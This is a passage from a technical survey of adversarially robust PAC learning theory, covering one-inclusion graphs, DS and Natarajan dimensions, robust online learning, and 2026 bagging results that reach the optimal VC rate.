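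The eight pairs of neighbours are data sets of size 2. We can replace a₁ in {a₁, b₁} with a₂, which has the opposite label and shares the perturbation p, or replace b₁ with b₄, which shares q. The same holds for the other pairs, so the data sets form a ring in which every vertex has full degree, and FD_U(H) = 2. To robustly shatter p and q together, H would need two a's that are each next to the same two b's. A ring of eight has no such inputs, so dim_U(H) = 1.

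### Cubes and pseudo-cubes

The proposal follows a development in multiclass learning, where a classifier chooses among more than two labels and no adversary is present. With many labels, the VC dimension has several possible generalizations. Two of them matter here:

- The *Natarajan dimension* is the largest n for which there are n points, and two different labels for each point, such that H produces all 2^n combinations. The combinations form a cube.
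- The *DS dimension*, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, is the largest n for which H produces a *pseudo-cube* on some n points. This is a finite, non-empty set of labellings in which, for every labelling and every point, another labelling in the set differs from it at that point only.

With two labels, every pseudo-cube is a cube and both dimensions equal the VC dimension, but with more labels the two dimensions can differ. Suppose a class produces these six labellings of two points: (1, 4), (2, 4), (2, 5), (3, 5), (3, 6) and (1, 6). Each has a neighbour that differs only in the first label and another that differs only in the second, so the DS dimension is 2. But no two first labels combine with the same two second labels, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. The ring of eight inputs above is the robust counterpart, except that its number of a's must be even because the labels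 +1 and −1 have to alternate.

Natarajan asked in 1989 whether the Natarajan dimension characterizes learnability when the number of labels is unbounded. Brukhim and colleagues answered in 2022 that it does not, and that the DS dimension does. They constructed an unlearnable class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. Small pseudo-cubes without larger cubes are easy to draw, and one of their examples has three dimensions, 54 labellings and 27 labels. To get them in every dimension, they used a difficult geometric construction by Tadeusz Januszkiewicz and Jacek Świątkowski.

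The word "finite" matters in both definitions. Brukhim and colleagues describe a learnable class with infinitely many labels in which every labelling has a neighbour at every point. The labellings form an infinite tree, and every finite part of that tree contains a labelling with too few neighbours for the part to be a pseudo-cube.

### Two conjectures

The analogy suggests that dim_U(H), which looks for cubes, plays the part of the Natarajan dimension and that FD_U(H) plays the part of the DS dimension. Montasser and colleagues accordingly made two conjectures in 2022:

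1. For fixed ε and δ, the realizable sample complexity of every pair (H, U) is within constant factors of FD_U(H).
2. For every n, some pair has D_U(H) at least n while dim_U(H) stays below a fixed constant.

The second conjecture implies that the robust shattering dimension does not determine robust learnability. The ring of eight shows only that dim_U(H) can be smaller than FD_U(H). Proving the conjecture requires a gap between dim_U(H) and D_U(H) that grows without limit.

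Conjecture 1 consists of an upper and a lower bound, and Montasser and colleagues prove neither. In multiclass learning, the lower bound follows by averaging. An edge of the multiclass graph joins all labellings that agree except at one point. The learner predicts one of them and is wrong on the rest, which are at least half of the labellings in the edge. The average out-degree in a pseudo-cube of dimension n is therefore at least n/2.

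The same counting argument fails in the global graph, where one prediction can be right for many data sets and wrong for only one. In the earlier case with four inputs, the example 4− gives the data set {1+, 4−} edges to {1+, 2+}, {1+, 3+} and {1+, 4+}. If all three edges point away from {1+, 4−}, it is the only one of the four data sets with an outgoing edge. So full degree alone does not guarantee an average out-degree of n/2, and proving that a large FD_U(H) makes learning hard would take a different argument.

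For the upper bound, suppose FD_U(H) = f and the data sets have size f + 1. Every finite subgraph then has a vertex with adversarial degree at most f. A greedy method, which Brukhim and colleagues use for the multiclass graph, directs all of that vertex's edges away from it, removes the vertex and repeats. The resulting orientation has adversarial out-degrees of at most f, which gives a learner with expected robust risk at most f/(f + 1).

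An error bounded away from 1 is useful when there are infinitely many labels. Brukhim and colleagues use this guarantee to build a short list of likely labels for each input, and then learn to choose from the list. The guarantee doesn't help when there are only two labels, because a list of two labels rules nothing out, and for f ≥ 1 a coin toss between the constant classifiers does at least as well. A proof of the upper bound would need good orientations for data sets much larger than f.

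Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed Conjecture 1 as an open problem in September 2026, and no resolution of Conjecture 2 was known by early December. Gourdeau and colleagues proved a result close to Conjecture 2, but for learners that must be computer programs. They define a computable version of the robust shattering dimension and show that its finiteness is necessary but not sufficient for robust learning by such programs. Their result leaves open whether a finite dim_U(H) is sufficient when the learner may be any mathematical function.

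## 2022 to early 2026: many labels, real-valued predictions and sequential data

The theorem about D_U(H) applies to two labels and random samples. Later work looked for a similar criterion for many labels, real-valued predictions, and data that an adversary chooses one item at a time. Of these three settings, only the last, sequential data, so far has an exact criterion for a given pair (H, U).

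### Many labels

With a finite number K of labels and no adversary, a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite, or equivalently when its *graph dimension* is finite. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given a reference label so that, for every subset, some hypothesis matches the reference labels on exactly that subset. The hypothesis may give the remaining points any other label, whereas the Natarajan dimension requires one particular alternative for each point. The graph dimension is therefore at least as large as the Natarajan dimension, and at most 4.67 log₂ K times as large.

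*On Robust Multiclass Learnability* (Xu and Liu, 2022) showed that neither the Natarajan dimension nor the graph dimension characterizes learnability under perturbation. If H contains every function and the perturbation set U(x) is the whole input space, both dimensions are infinite, yet H is robustly learnable because a learner only has to find the most common label. Xu and Liu also adapted the 2019 construction to get a class with graph dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn.

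Their paper covers only proper learners, and an improper learner can do better. The 2019 voting learner depends only on whether each hypothesis is right or wrong at each perturbation, and the graph dimension is the VC dimension of those right-or-wrong patterns. If more than half of the voters are right at a point, then so is the most common vote, however many labels there are. So a finite graph dimension is still enough for improper learning under every U.

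To get bounds that take account of U, Xu and Liu apply the two definitions to whole perturbation sets:

- The *adversarial graph dimension*, or AG-dimension, is the size of the largest set S whose points have reference labels f(x) such that, for every subset T, some hypothesis does the following. It gives f(x) to all of U(x) for each x in T, and it gives some other label to at least one point of U(x) for each remaining x in S.
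- The *adversarial Natarajan dimension*, or AN-dimension, is the size of the largest set S whose points each have two different labels f₁(x) and f₂(x) such that, for every subset T, some hypothesis gives f₁(x) to all of U(x) for x in T and f₂(x) to all of U(x) for the rest.

With two labels, the AG-dimension equals v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class. The AN-dimension equals the simple count of whole perturbation sets, which fails for touching intervals.

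Writing AG and AN for the two dimensions, Xu and Liu place the realizable sample complexity between

order (AN + log(1/δ))/ε and order (AG · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

In the agnostic case the lower bound is (AN + log(1/δ))/ε² and the upper bound is (AG + log(1/δ))/ε². RERM attains the upper bounds, by the usual argument for a loss class of finite VC dimension. The lower bounds follow by a reduction from ordinary binary learning. The reduction takes a set of AN points as in the definition, and represents label 1 at the j-th point by the example (xⱼ, f₁(xⱼ)) and label 0 by (xⱼ, f₂(xⱼ)). It interprets the trained classifier as predicting 1 at j if the classifier gives f₁(xⱼ) to all of U(xⱼ), and 0 otherwise. Every error in these binary predictions is a robust mistake, so a robust learner for H would also learn all labellings of AN points in the ordinary sense, which takes the stated number of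 examples. The argument also applies to improper learners.

For linear classifiers, the bounds nearly match. These classifiers compute a linear score for each of K labels from n input coordinates and output the label with the highest score. Xu and Liu found that, under norm-bounded attacks, the AN-dimension equals the ordinary Natarajan dimension, which lies between (n − 1)(K − 1) and nK. Multiplying an input by a large number keeps its label the same but moves it away from the decision boundaries, so any set shattered in the ordinary Natarajan sense can be scaled up until the allowed perturbations no longer change the labels of its points. The AG-dimension is at most of order nK log(nK).

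In general, the gap can be infinite. Xu and Liu present a class with AN-dimension 0 that is not robustly learnable. However, the class as printed includes a hypothesis that is robustly correct on every ball in the proof, so a proper learner could return it. The argument works if the class keeps only hypotheses that fail on a fixed share of the balls, as in the 2019 construction.

Even together, the AN-dimension and AG-dimension do not determine whether a class is learnable. The touching intervals have AN-dimension 0 and infinite AG-dimension, and no learner succeeds on them. The 2019 class that no proper learner can learn has the same two values, but an improper learner can learn it without data. Adding the constant classifier +1 to that class leaves both values unchanged and makes it learnable by a proper learner too.

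Xu and Liu leave a characterization open. For improper learners, the global one-inclusion graph looks like the better approach, because the argument of Montasser and colleagues compares two data sets at a time and doesn't seem to depend on there being only two labels. The learner would output a label if one of that label's data sets is dominant over those with every other label, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A single number may still not determine the sample size. Even without an adversary, *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) shows that the agnostic rate depends on both the DS and the Natarajan dimension.

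### Real-valued predictions

Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, study classes H of functions with values between 0 and 1. The set U(x) of allowed perturbations of x can be any set that contains x. The loss of h on (x, y) is the largest value of |h(z) − y| over z in U(x), or a power of that value, and the learner's expected loss must be within ε of the smallest expected loss in H.

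The relevant dimension depends on a scale γ. H *γ-shatters* the points x₁, …, x_r if there are levels s₁, …, s_r such that, for every way of marking the points "high" or "low", some function in H is at least sᵢ + γ at every high point and at most sᵢ − γ at every low one. The *fat-shattering dimension* fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that H γ-shatters.

For functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1, the values at two neighbouring points can move up and down independently by γ exactly when the points are at least 2γ apart. So fat(γ) is 1 + 1/(2γ) rounded down, which is 6 at γ = 0.1 and 51 at γ = 0.01. The dimension is finite at every scale but grows without limit as γ shrinks. For a class of functions that take only the values 0 and 1, fat(γ) equals the VC dimension for every γ up to 1/2.

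Attias and Hanneke proved that if fat(γ) is finite at every scale, H is robustly learnable under every U, in both the realizable and the agnostic case. For absolute error, and up to logarithmic factors, their agnostic bound is of order

fat · fat*/ε²,

where both dimensions are taken at a scale proportional to ε, and fat* is the dual dimension, with points and functions swapped. Like d*, fat* can be exponentially large in the primal dimension.

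The learner follows the plan of the 2019 compression scheme, but real values cause a difficulty at the boosting step. Boosting works for classifiers because their mistakes fall on particular examples. A real-valued function can spread a moderate error evenly over the whole sample, and then no reweighting exposes it. Attias and Hanneke therefore turn the problem back into one with right and wrong answers by giving each example its own cutoff:

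1. Run RERM on the whole sample to get a function h\*. The cutoff of an example is the largest error that h\* makes on any of its perturbations.
2. Give every perturbation the label and cutoff of its example. For each small subset of the sample, find a function in H that stays within the cutoffs on that subset, up to an error of order ε. These functions form a pool.
3. Keep a finite set of perturbations such that every other perturbation is within order ε of one of them in the errors of all functions in the pool. (Merging only identical patterns, as in 2019, is not enough, because real-valued errors rarely coincide exactly.)
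4. Boost over the perturbations that remain. For any weights on them, some function in the pool stays close to the cutoffs on clearly more than half of the weight.
5. Shorten the resulting list to about fat* functions and predict their median.

If more than half of the predictions at z lie within some distance of y, so does their median, so the final predictor is nearly as good as h\* on every example. Each function in the list is determined by a number of examples roughly equal to the fat-shattering dimension, together with their cutoffs recorded to a precision of order ε. The compression bound for the agnostic case then completes the argument.

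The cutoffs have to vary because the best function in H may be robust on some inputs but not others. Suppose this function fits the unperturbed data perfectly, is flat on half of the inputs and has slope 1 on the other half. If the adversary can shift an input by 0.1, the function's robust error is 0 well inside the flat half and 0.1 inside the sloping half. With one cutoff for all examples, Attias and Hanneke could guarantee only an error of √OPT + ε, where OPT is the smallest robust error in H, so an OPT of 0.04 gives a guarantee of 0.2 + ε.

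Replacing the median with an average gives a proper learner whenever H is convex, meaning that every weighted average of functions in H is also in H. For example, the functions with slope at most 1 form a convex class. The 2019 class that no proper learner can robustly learn is not convex, since the average of two different 0–1 functions takes the value 1/2 somewhere. The bound for the average is larger than for the median, of order fat³ · fat*/ε⁵. A few bad predictions can distort an average but not a median, so each function has to be close to the cutoffs on all but a share ε of the weight, which takes more examples per function.

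Robust learnability with respect to a given U does not require a finite fat-shattering dimension. For example, suppose H contains every function, so that fat(γ) is infinite at every scale γ up to 1/2, and U(x) is the whole input space. Replacing any function with a constant equal to one of its values never increases the robust loss, so the learner only has to find the best constant. Attias and Hanneke leave open what condition is necessary.

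For question (b), which asks about all U at once, the fat-shattering dimension does settle agnostic learnability. It must be finite at every scale γ because U(x) = {x} is one of the choices, and agnostic regression requires this even without an adversary. The dimension does not settle realizable learnability. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, recall a class in which the low-order digits of each function value encode the whole function. One exact label therefore identifies the function, although the class has infinite fat-shattering dimension. The same paper characterizes realizable regression without an adversary, using a dimension based on one-inclusion graphs and partly inspired by the 2022 work on robustness.

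Without an adversary, every learnable two-label class has a compression scheme whose size doesn't depend on the sample. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2024) constructs a robustly learnable class with no such scheme, so the existence of one is not an exact criterion for robust learnability.

### Sequential data

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, drops the assumption that examples are drawn at random. In each round, the adversary shows the learner a perturbed input z, and the learner predicts its label. The adversary then reveals an original input x with z in U(x), together with the correct label y. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in H must be robustly correct on all the revealed examples, and the learner tries to make few mistakes in total.

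Without perturbations, the *Littlestone dimension* determines how many mistakes a learner must make in this game. It is defined using full binary trees with an input at every branching point, where the two branches stand for the two labels. H shatters such a tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis in H gives all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that it equals the best mistake bound for deterministic learners, and randomizing can at most halve the expected number of mistakes, as *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) notes. The dimension is at least d and can be infinite even when d is 1. This happens for thresholds, because the adversary can always ask about a point in the middle of the interval where the cut may still lie and then declare the prediction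 wrong.

Ashkezari's dimension L_U(H) is the greatest depth of a tree that H shatters. Each branching point holds two inputs, x⁺ and x⁻, such that U(x⁺) and U(x⁻) overlap. The branch for +1 adds the example (x⁺, +1) to the path, and the other branch adds (x⁻, −1). H shatters the tree if, for every path, some hypothesis is robustly correct on all the path's examples. If U(x) = {x}, then x⁺ = x⁻ and L_U(H) is the Littlestone dimension. A robustly shattered set corresponds to a shattered tree in which all branching points at the same depth hold the same pair, so L_U(H) is at least dim_U(H).

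L_U(H) is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, because using the shared perturbation at each branching point turns the tree into an ordinary one, but it can be smaller. In the earlier case with inputs 1 to 4, all five thresholds, and an adversary that can move an input by one step, the Littlestone dimension is 2 but L_U(H) = 1. The learner predicts ++−− until it makes a mistake. If the true label was −1, the revealed example rules out every threshold that is robustly right on any positive example, so all later labels are −1. Likewise, after a mistake on a positive example, all later labels are +1. For thresholds on the whole line, perturbations don't help the learner. If the adversary can move inputs by 0.05, it can ask about z with z − 0.05 and z + 0.05 as the two possible originals, and the answer places the cut on one side of z just as an ordinary label would.

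The best possible mistake bound in the realizable case is exactly L_U(H). To force that many mistakes, the adversary walks down a shattered tree. At each branching point, it shows the learner a perturbation shared by the two inputs, then reveals the example whose label the learner did not predict.

For the upper bound, Ashkezari first considers an easier game in which the learner sees both candidates, x⁺ and x⁻, and must choose between them. The learner keeps the hypotheses that have been robustly right on everything so far. For each candidate, it computes the dimension L_U of the hypotheses that would remain, then picks the candidate with the larger value. Every mistake then lowers the dimension by at least 1, because if both remaining sets had kept the old value, joining their trees under the pair (x⁺, x⁻) would give a deeper tree.

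In the real game the learner sees only z, so it compares every pair of possible originals and predicts by the dominance rule of the 2022 graph learner. If the prediction is wrong, the true original must have lost its comparison with another candidate, and the learner replays that pair as a mistake in the easier game. The learner therefore makes at most L_U(H) mistakes. The same proof works for any number of labels, even infinitely many, if each branching point also specifies two different labels.

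For a given U, the published results compare as follows:

| Setting | Quantity | If finite | If infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many labels, random sample | AG-dimension | learnable | undecided |
| Many labels, random sample | AN-dimension | undecided | not learnable |
| Real values, random sample | fat-shattering dimension at every scale | learnable | undecided |
| Many labels, sequence | L_U(H) | at most L_U(H) mistakes | no finite mistake bound |

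The criterion for sequential data can be simpler than D_U(H) because the adversary needs only one hard pair at a time, chosen after seeing the learner's last answer. A tree represents exactly this kind of strategy. With random data the adversary cannot adapt in this way, so D_U(H) has to account for many data sets at once.

A finite L_U(H) also implies robust PAC learnability. In the proof, the sequential learner processes m random examples, and the adversary picks a perturbation that the current classifier misclassifies whenever one exists. At most L_U(H) of the m classifiers the learner uses fail on their next example, so one picked uniformly at random has expected robust risk at most L_U(H)/m. The converse is false, because thresholds are robustly PAC learnable but have infinite L_U(H).

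When no hypothesis in H is robustly right in every round, the learner is measured by its *regret*, which is its number of mistakes minus the number of robust mistakes of the best hypothesis in H. For two labels and T rounds, Ashkezari proves that the best expected regret is at least of order √(T · L_U(H)) and at most of order √(T · L_U(H) · log T). The proof of the upper bound runs many copies of the realizable learner, each of which updates only on its own set of at most L_U(H) rounds. One copy updates on the right rounds, and a standard method for combining expert advice does nearly as well as that copy. It is not known whether the factor √(log T) is needed.

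### Sequences with an unknown perturbation map

If the Littlestone dimension of H is finite, a learner does not need to know U. The robustly correct hypothesis labels every perturbed input z correctly, so Littlestone's algorithm can train on these inputs directly. Knowing U helps only when L_U(H) is smaller than the Littlestone dimension.

For that case, Ashkezari assumes that the true map belongs to a known finite family G, and that the data are realizable. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each map in G. If L* is the largest dimension that any map in the family gives, combining the copies' advice keeps the expected number of mistakes below

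L* + order (√(L* log|G|) + log|G|).

This is useless if even one wrong candidate has infinite dimension. A different rule has a mistake bound that depends on the dimension of only one candidate, the true map, whose dimension is L. The learner follows the majority of the copies, discards every copy that errs, and starts again with all of them when none are left. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining copies, and the copy with the true map errs at most L times, so the learner restarts at most L times. The total number of mistakes is of order (L + 1) log|G|. With 1,024 candidate maps and L = 3, it is at most 43.

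These learners need the original input after every round, because they discard hypotheses that are not robustly correct on it. In practice, someone who receives a doctored image may never see the original. Ashkezari lists learning without the original input as an open problem, along with infinite families of perturbation maps and real-valued predictions.

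## August and September 2026: robust learning at the ordinary VC rate

Seven years after the first general bound, two papers settled question (b) for the realizable case. Montasser in August 2026 and Hanneke and Shaeiri in September proved independently that, for every class H of VC dimension d and every U, robust learning takes at most order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. This is the rate of ordinary learning, so the bound is optimal up to a constant factor. The earlier bound grew with d·d*, which can be exponential in d. Nobody had improved on that exponential dependence by February 2025, as Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner noted in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025). Montasser reports using ChatGPT and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol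 Pro and Fable 5.

### Many hypotheses that fail in different places

Both learners run RERM on many random parts of the sample and take a majority vote. A single run of RERM is not enough, because in the 2019 construction with one hypothesis per string of bits, RERM may return the hypothesis that makes a robust mistake on every example outside the training sample. The robust risk of that hypothesis is close to 1 if the construction has many more points than the sample.

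But the perturbations on which RERM fails depend on its training sample. Suppose we choose one perturbation φ(x) in U(x) for every x before drawing the sample. The functions that map x to h(φ(x)), for h in H, form a class of VC dimension at most d, because if they shatter some inputs, H shatters the corresponding perturbations. In the realizable case, RERM correctly labels every perturbation of its training examples, including the chosen ones. It therefore gives a function in this new class that agrees with the sample, and by the classical theory its average error at φ(x) after m examples is at most of order (d/m) log(m/d).

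This works for any φ that does not depend on the sample. In particular, φ(x) can be the perturbation of x that RERM gets wrong most often over random samples. Montasser describes the step as swapping the order of a maximum and an average:

- For each sample, take the worst z in U(x), then average over samples and over x. The result can stay above a constant at every sample size.
- For each z, average over samples, then take the worst z in U(x) and average over x. The result is at most of order (d/m) log(m/d).

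So for most x and every perturbation z of x, only a small share of the hypotheses that RERM produces from different samples are wrong at z. A majority vote over these hypotheses is wrong at z only if at least half of them are, so by Markov's inequality the vote is robustly correct on most x.

This argument assumes fresh samples, but a real learner has only one sample and must train on overlapping parts of it. The argument also leaves an extra logarithm in the bound. The two papers deal with these problems differently.

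### Voting over every subset

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their learner *binomial bagging*. Given m examples, it runs RERM on each subset A of the sample to get a hypothesis h_A, then labels each point by a majority vote of the 2^m hypotheses. Every subset counts equally, as if it were drawn by keeping each example independently with probability 1/2. RERM must break ties by a fixed rule, so that the same subset always gives the same hypothesis.

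The proof counts leave-one-out mistakes. Let q be the number of examples in the sample on which the learner makes a robust mistake after training on the other m − 1. When example i is left out, the learner votes over the subsets of the remaining examples, and these are exactly the subsets of the full sample that omit i. The same 2^m hypotheses therefore describe all m ways of leaving one example out.

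The 2019 construction illustrates why q stays small. All correct labels are +1, and at most one hypothesis gives −1 to any given point. So if the vote is wrong at some z in U(xᵢ), RERM must return the same hypothesis for at least half of the subsets that omit i, which is at least a quarter of all subsets. It can return at most four hypotheses that often. If a hypothesis is robustly wrong on r of the examples, RERM can return it only for subsets that omit all r, which make up a share 2^(−r) of all subsets. So r is at most 2 for each of these hypotheses, and the learner makes at most 4 · 2 = 8 leave-one-out mistakes, however large the sample is.

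In a general class, many hypotheses can be wrong at the same point, so the proof counts patterns of mistakes instead of hypotheses. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of patterns. It states that a class of VC dimension d ≥ 1 can label q ≥ d points in at most

C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, d) ≤ (eq/d)^d

ways, where C(q, j) is the number of ways to choose j points out of q. For d = 1 and q = 60, that is 61 of the 2^60 conceivable labellings.

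Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60d on every robustly realizable sample. If d = 0, H has only one hypothesis and the learner makes no mistakes. The proof below covers d ≥ 1.

1. For each of the q examples with a leave-one-out mistake, fix a *witness*, a point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the vote is wrong when example i is left out.
2. Of the 2^(m−1) subsets that omit i, at least half give a hypothesis that is wrong at zᵢ. That is at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the witnesses.
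3. Let g be the share of subsets whose hypothesis is wrong at q/5 or more of the witnesses. No hypothesis is wrong at more than q of them, so the average is at most g·q + (1 − g)·q/5. Since the average is at least q/4, g is at least 1/16.
4. Record for each of these subsets which witnesses its hypothesis gets wrong. Flipping labels does not change how many patterns a class can produce, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns (if q < d, there is nothing to prove). Some pattern with at least q/5 mistakes therefore comes from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
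5. Every subset that gives this pattern must omit every example whose witness the pattern marks as wrong, because RERM is right on all perturbations of the examples it trains on. At most 2^(m−q/5) subsets omit that many given examples.

Comparing the last two steps gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 · 163^d. The inequality fails for d = 1, where it would require 4,096 ≤ 2,610, and for every larger q and d, so q is below 60d.

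The perturbation sets enter the proof only through the witnesses, one point per example. Once these are chosen, neither the size of U(x) nor d* matters. By exchangeability, the learner's expected robust risk after m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. For d = 20, 12,000 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of at most 10%, whereas d·d* can be nearly 42 million.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also sketch a proof from information theory. It draws a random subset A and considers which witnesses h_A gets wrong. Every mistake means that A omitted the corresponding example, and an omitted example leads to a mistake with probability at least 1/2. Each of the q outcomes, right or wrong, therefore carries at least 0.31 bits about whether its example is in A. Because A includes or omits each example independently, these amounts add up to at least 0.31q bits. But the pattern of outcomes has at most (eq/d)^d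 possible values, so it can carry at most d log₂(eq/d) bits. These bounds contradict each other once q reaches 19d, so the constant 60 can be lowered. Without an adversary, the 1994 orientation achieves d.

### The bootstrap proof

Montasser uses the older form of bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Each voter trains on a *bootstrap sample*, drawn at random with replacement from the training sample, so some examples appear several times and others not at all.

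Montasser avoids the extra logarithm by bounding a second moment. For a fixed choice of perturbations φ, let p(x) be the probability, over random samples of size m, that RERM is wrong at φ(x). The average of p(x) over x can be of order (d/m) log(m/d), but the average of p(x)² is at most c·d/m for some constant c. p(x)² is the probability that the hypotheses RERM learns from two independent samples are both wrong at φ(x), which happens less often than one of them being wrong.

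The second-moment bound comes from ordinary learning, where it explains why a majority vote needs only three hypotheses. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, split the sample into three parts, ran empirical risk minimization on each and took a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three hypotheses are wrong. For each of the three pairs, the expected probability that both are wrong is at most c·d/m, so the vote's expected error is at most 3c·d/m. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, showed that the same vote achieves the optimal rate with high probability.

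Since the bound holds for every φ, Montasser can again let φ(x) be the perturbation of x that fools RERM most often. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing an x with a perturbation that fools RERM on at least a fraction θ of samples is at most c·d/(θ²m).

The next step applies this to a fixed robustly realizable data set of n examples, with D uniform over them. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 draws misses example i with probability at least 1/e, and is then a bootstrap sample of the other n − 1 examples. If the vote over RERM's hypotheses from those samples is wrong at some z in U(xᵢ), at least half of them are wrong at z, so at least a share 1/(2e), or about 18%, of the hypotheses from bootstrap samples of all n examples are wrong there. Setting θ = 1/(2e) shows that this can happen for at most order d of the n examples, the same kind of leave-one-out bound as 60d.

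### From expected risk to high probability

A leave-one-out bound controls only the expected risk. Training on several separate samples would give a high-probability bound, but it would multiply the sample size by about log(1/δ). Both papers instead use a 2023 technique by Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and two co-authors, which adds only a log(1/δ)/ε term to the sample size.

For each t from m/4 to m − 1, bagging produces a classifier f_t from the first t examples, and we test f_t on example t + 1. We can count the robust mistakes in these tests in two ways.

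In the forward direction, example t + 1 is independent of f_t, so the probability of a mistake on it is the robust risk of f_t. By a standard concentration inequality, with high probability the sum of these risks is at most a constant times the number of mistakes, plus a term of order log(1/δ).

Going backwards, suppose we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order. Each is equally likely to be the one held out for the test, so the probability of a mistake is at most 60d/(t + 1). From t = m/4 to m − 1, these probabilities add up to at most 60d · ln 4, or about 83d. Starting at t = 1 would give a factor of ln m instead of ln 4. The number of mistakes is therefore at most of order d + log(1/δ) with high probability.

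Together, the two counts imply that the average robust risk of the 3m/4 classifiers is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. The final learner takes a majority vote over them. If this vote is wrong at some z in U(x), at least half of the f_t are wrong at z, so the robust risk of the vote is at most twice the average, which proves the optimal rate.

### The 2022 dimension is at most 180d

The leave-one-out bound also settles Conjecture 3 of Montasser and colleagues (2022), that the dimension D_U(H) is at most a constant times d for every U.

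Binomial bagging directly gives an orientation of the global one-inclusion graph. For an edge labelled z between two data sets that share n − 1 examples, the learner is trained on the shared examples, and the edge points towards the data set whose remaining example has the label that the learner gives z. An example (xᵢ, yᵢ) in a data set has an outgoing edge only if the learner, trained on the rest of the data set, is wrong at some z in U(xᵢ). The adversarial out-degree is therefore at most the number of leave-one-out mistakes, which is at most 60d.

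The 2022 method for turning an arbitrary learner into an orientation lost a constant factor because it trained the learner on random draws from the data set. Binomial bagging avoids this loss because it is deterministic, does not depend on the order of the examples, and satisfies its bound on every data set.

By definition, D_U(H) is the largest n for which some finite subgraph forces an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. No subgraph can force more than 60d, so n/3 ≤ 60d and

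D_U(H) ≤ 180d for every U.

This proves Conjecture 3. Montasser's bootstrap bound also proves it, with a different constant. Since D_U(H) is at least d when U(x) = {x}, the maximum of D_U(H) over all U is between d and 180d.

For a given U, however, D_U(H) can be far below d, for example when H contains every classifier and U(x) is the whole input space. The new bound does not identify which maps U make a class this easy to learn.

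### The dual dimension counts calls to RERM

The dual VC dimension d* still affects the computation, but no longer the number of examples. Binomial bagging as described needs 2^m runs of RERM, and the full bootstrap vote needs even more. A practical version votes over a random sample of the subsets. As in the 2019 learner, on the order of d* voters are enough to keep the share of correct votes close to that of the full vote at all points simultaneously.

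Sampling changes the shares slightly, which could reverse a close vote, so both papers prove a stronger leave-one-out bound. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, an example already counts as bad if at least a quarter of the hypotheses trained without it are wrong at one of its perturbations. The counting proof still works with a larger constant, so the number of bad examples is still of order d. On all other examples, an error of up to 1/4 in the shares cannot reverse the full vote.

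Montasser's learner makes order d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM in total. For each voter it picks a random t between m/4 and m − 1 and trains on t draws with replacement from the first t examples, so a single set of voters also averages over t. The bagging calls can all run in parallel because none depends on the result of another, whereas the boosting step of the 2019 learner had to run in sequence. When d* is modest, as for halfspaces, an efficient RERM algorithm now gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable case.

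A single call to RERM can be enough under extra assumptions. Ashtiani and colleagues study robust learning with *tolerance*, in which the adversary can move x by a distance r, but the learner competes only with hypotheses that withstand moves of up to (1 + γ)r. Their learner runs RERM once against the larger moves, then gives each z the more common predicted label in a small ball around it, which removes isolated mistakes. The number of examples it needs grows with the dimension p of the input space. The table omits δ, constants and, in the first three rows, further logarithmic factors.

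| Learner | Assumption on U | Calls to RERM | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RERM alone | at most k perturbations per input | 1 | d log k/ε |
| RERM, then smoothing | balls in p dimensions, tolerance γ | 1 | d·p·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε |
| Boosting, 2019 | none | m^d | d·d*/ε |
| Bagging, 2026 | none | d* | d/ε |

### Why fewer than d* calls can fail

Since d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, using fewer voters would be preferable. Montasser proved that a learner that can access H only through calls to RERM cannot do this in general. For every d and every sample size m, there is a finite family of classes, all with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, such that every learner making at most d* − 1 calls fails on at least one class in the family. For that class and some robustly realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

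To build such a class, let B = 2^d − 1, so that d* = 2B + 1, and take a very large number of hypotheses. For each label b and each set J of at most B hypotheses, there is a point that the hypotheses in J label −b and all others label b. The input space contains many copies of this collection, each in its own random order, so the learner can recognize a point in a new copy only by the labels the hypotheses give it.

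One hypothesis is the secret target. To generate an example, pick a random copy, a random label y and a random set A that contains almost all hypotheses but never the target. The adversary can move the example to any point of that copy with b = y and J contained in A. Hypotheses outside A label all of these points y, while each hypothesis in A is wrong at the point where J contains only that hypothesis. The target therefore has robust risk zero, and any other hypothesis is robustly wrong on almost every example. There are so many hypotheses that a large number of them fit the training sample by luck, and RERM is unlikely to return the target in d* − 1 calls.

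For d = 1, we have B = 1 and d* = 3. Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives f₁ and f₂. Each copy contains these two points:

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | The target and all other hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, with b = +1 and J = {f₁} | − | + | + |
| p′, with b = −1 and J = {f₂} | − | + | − |

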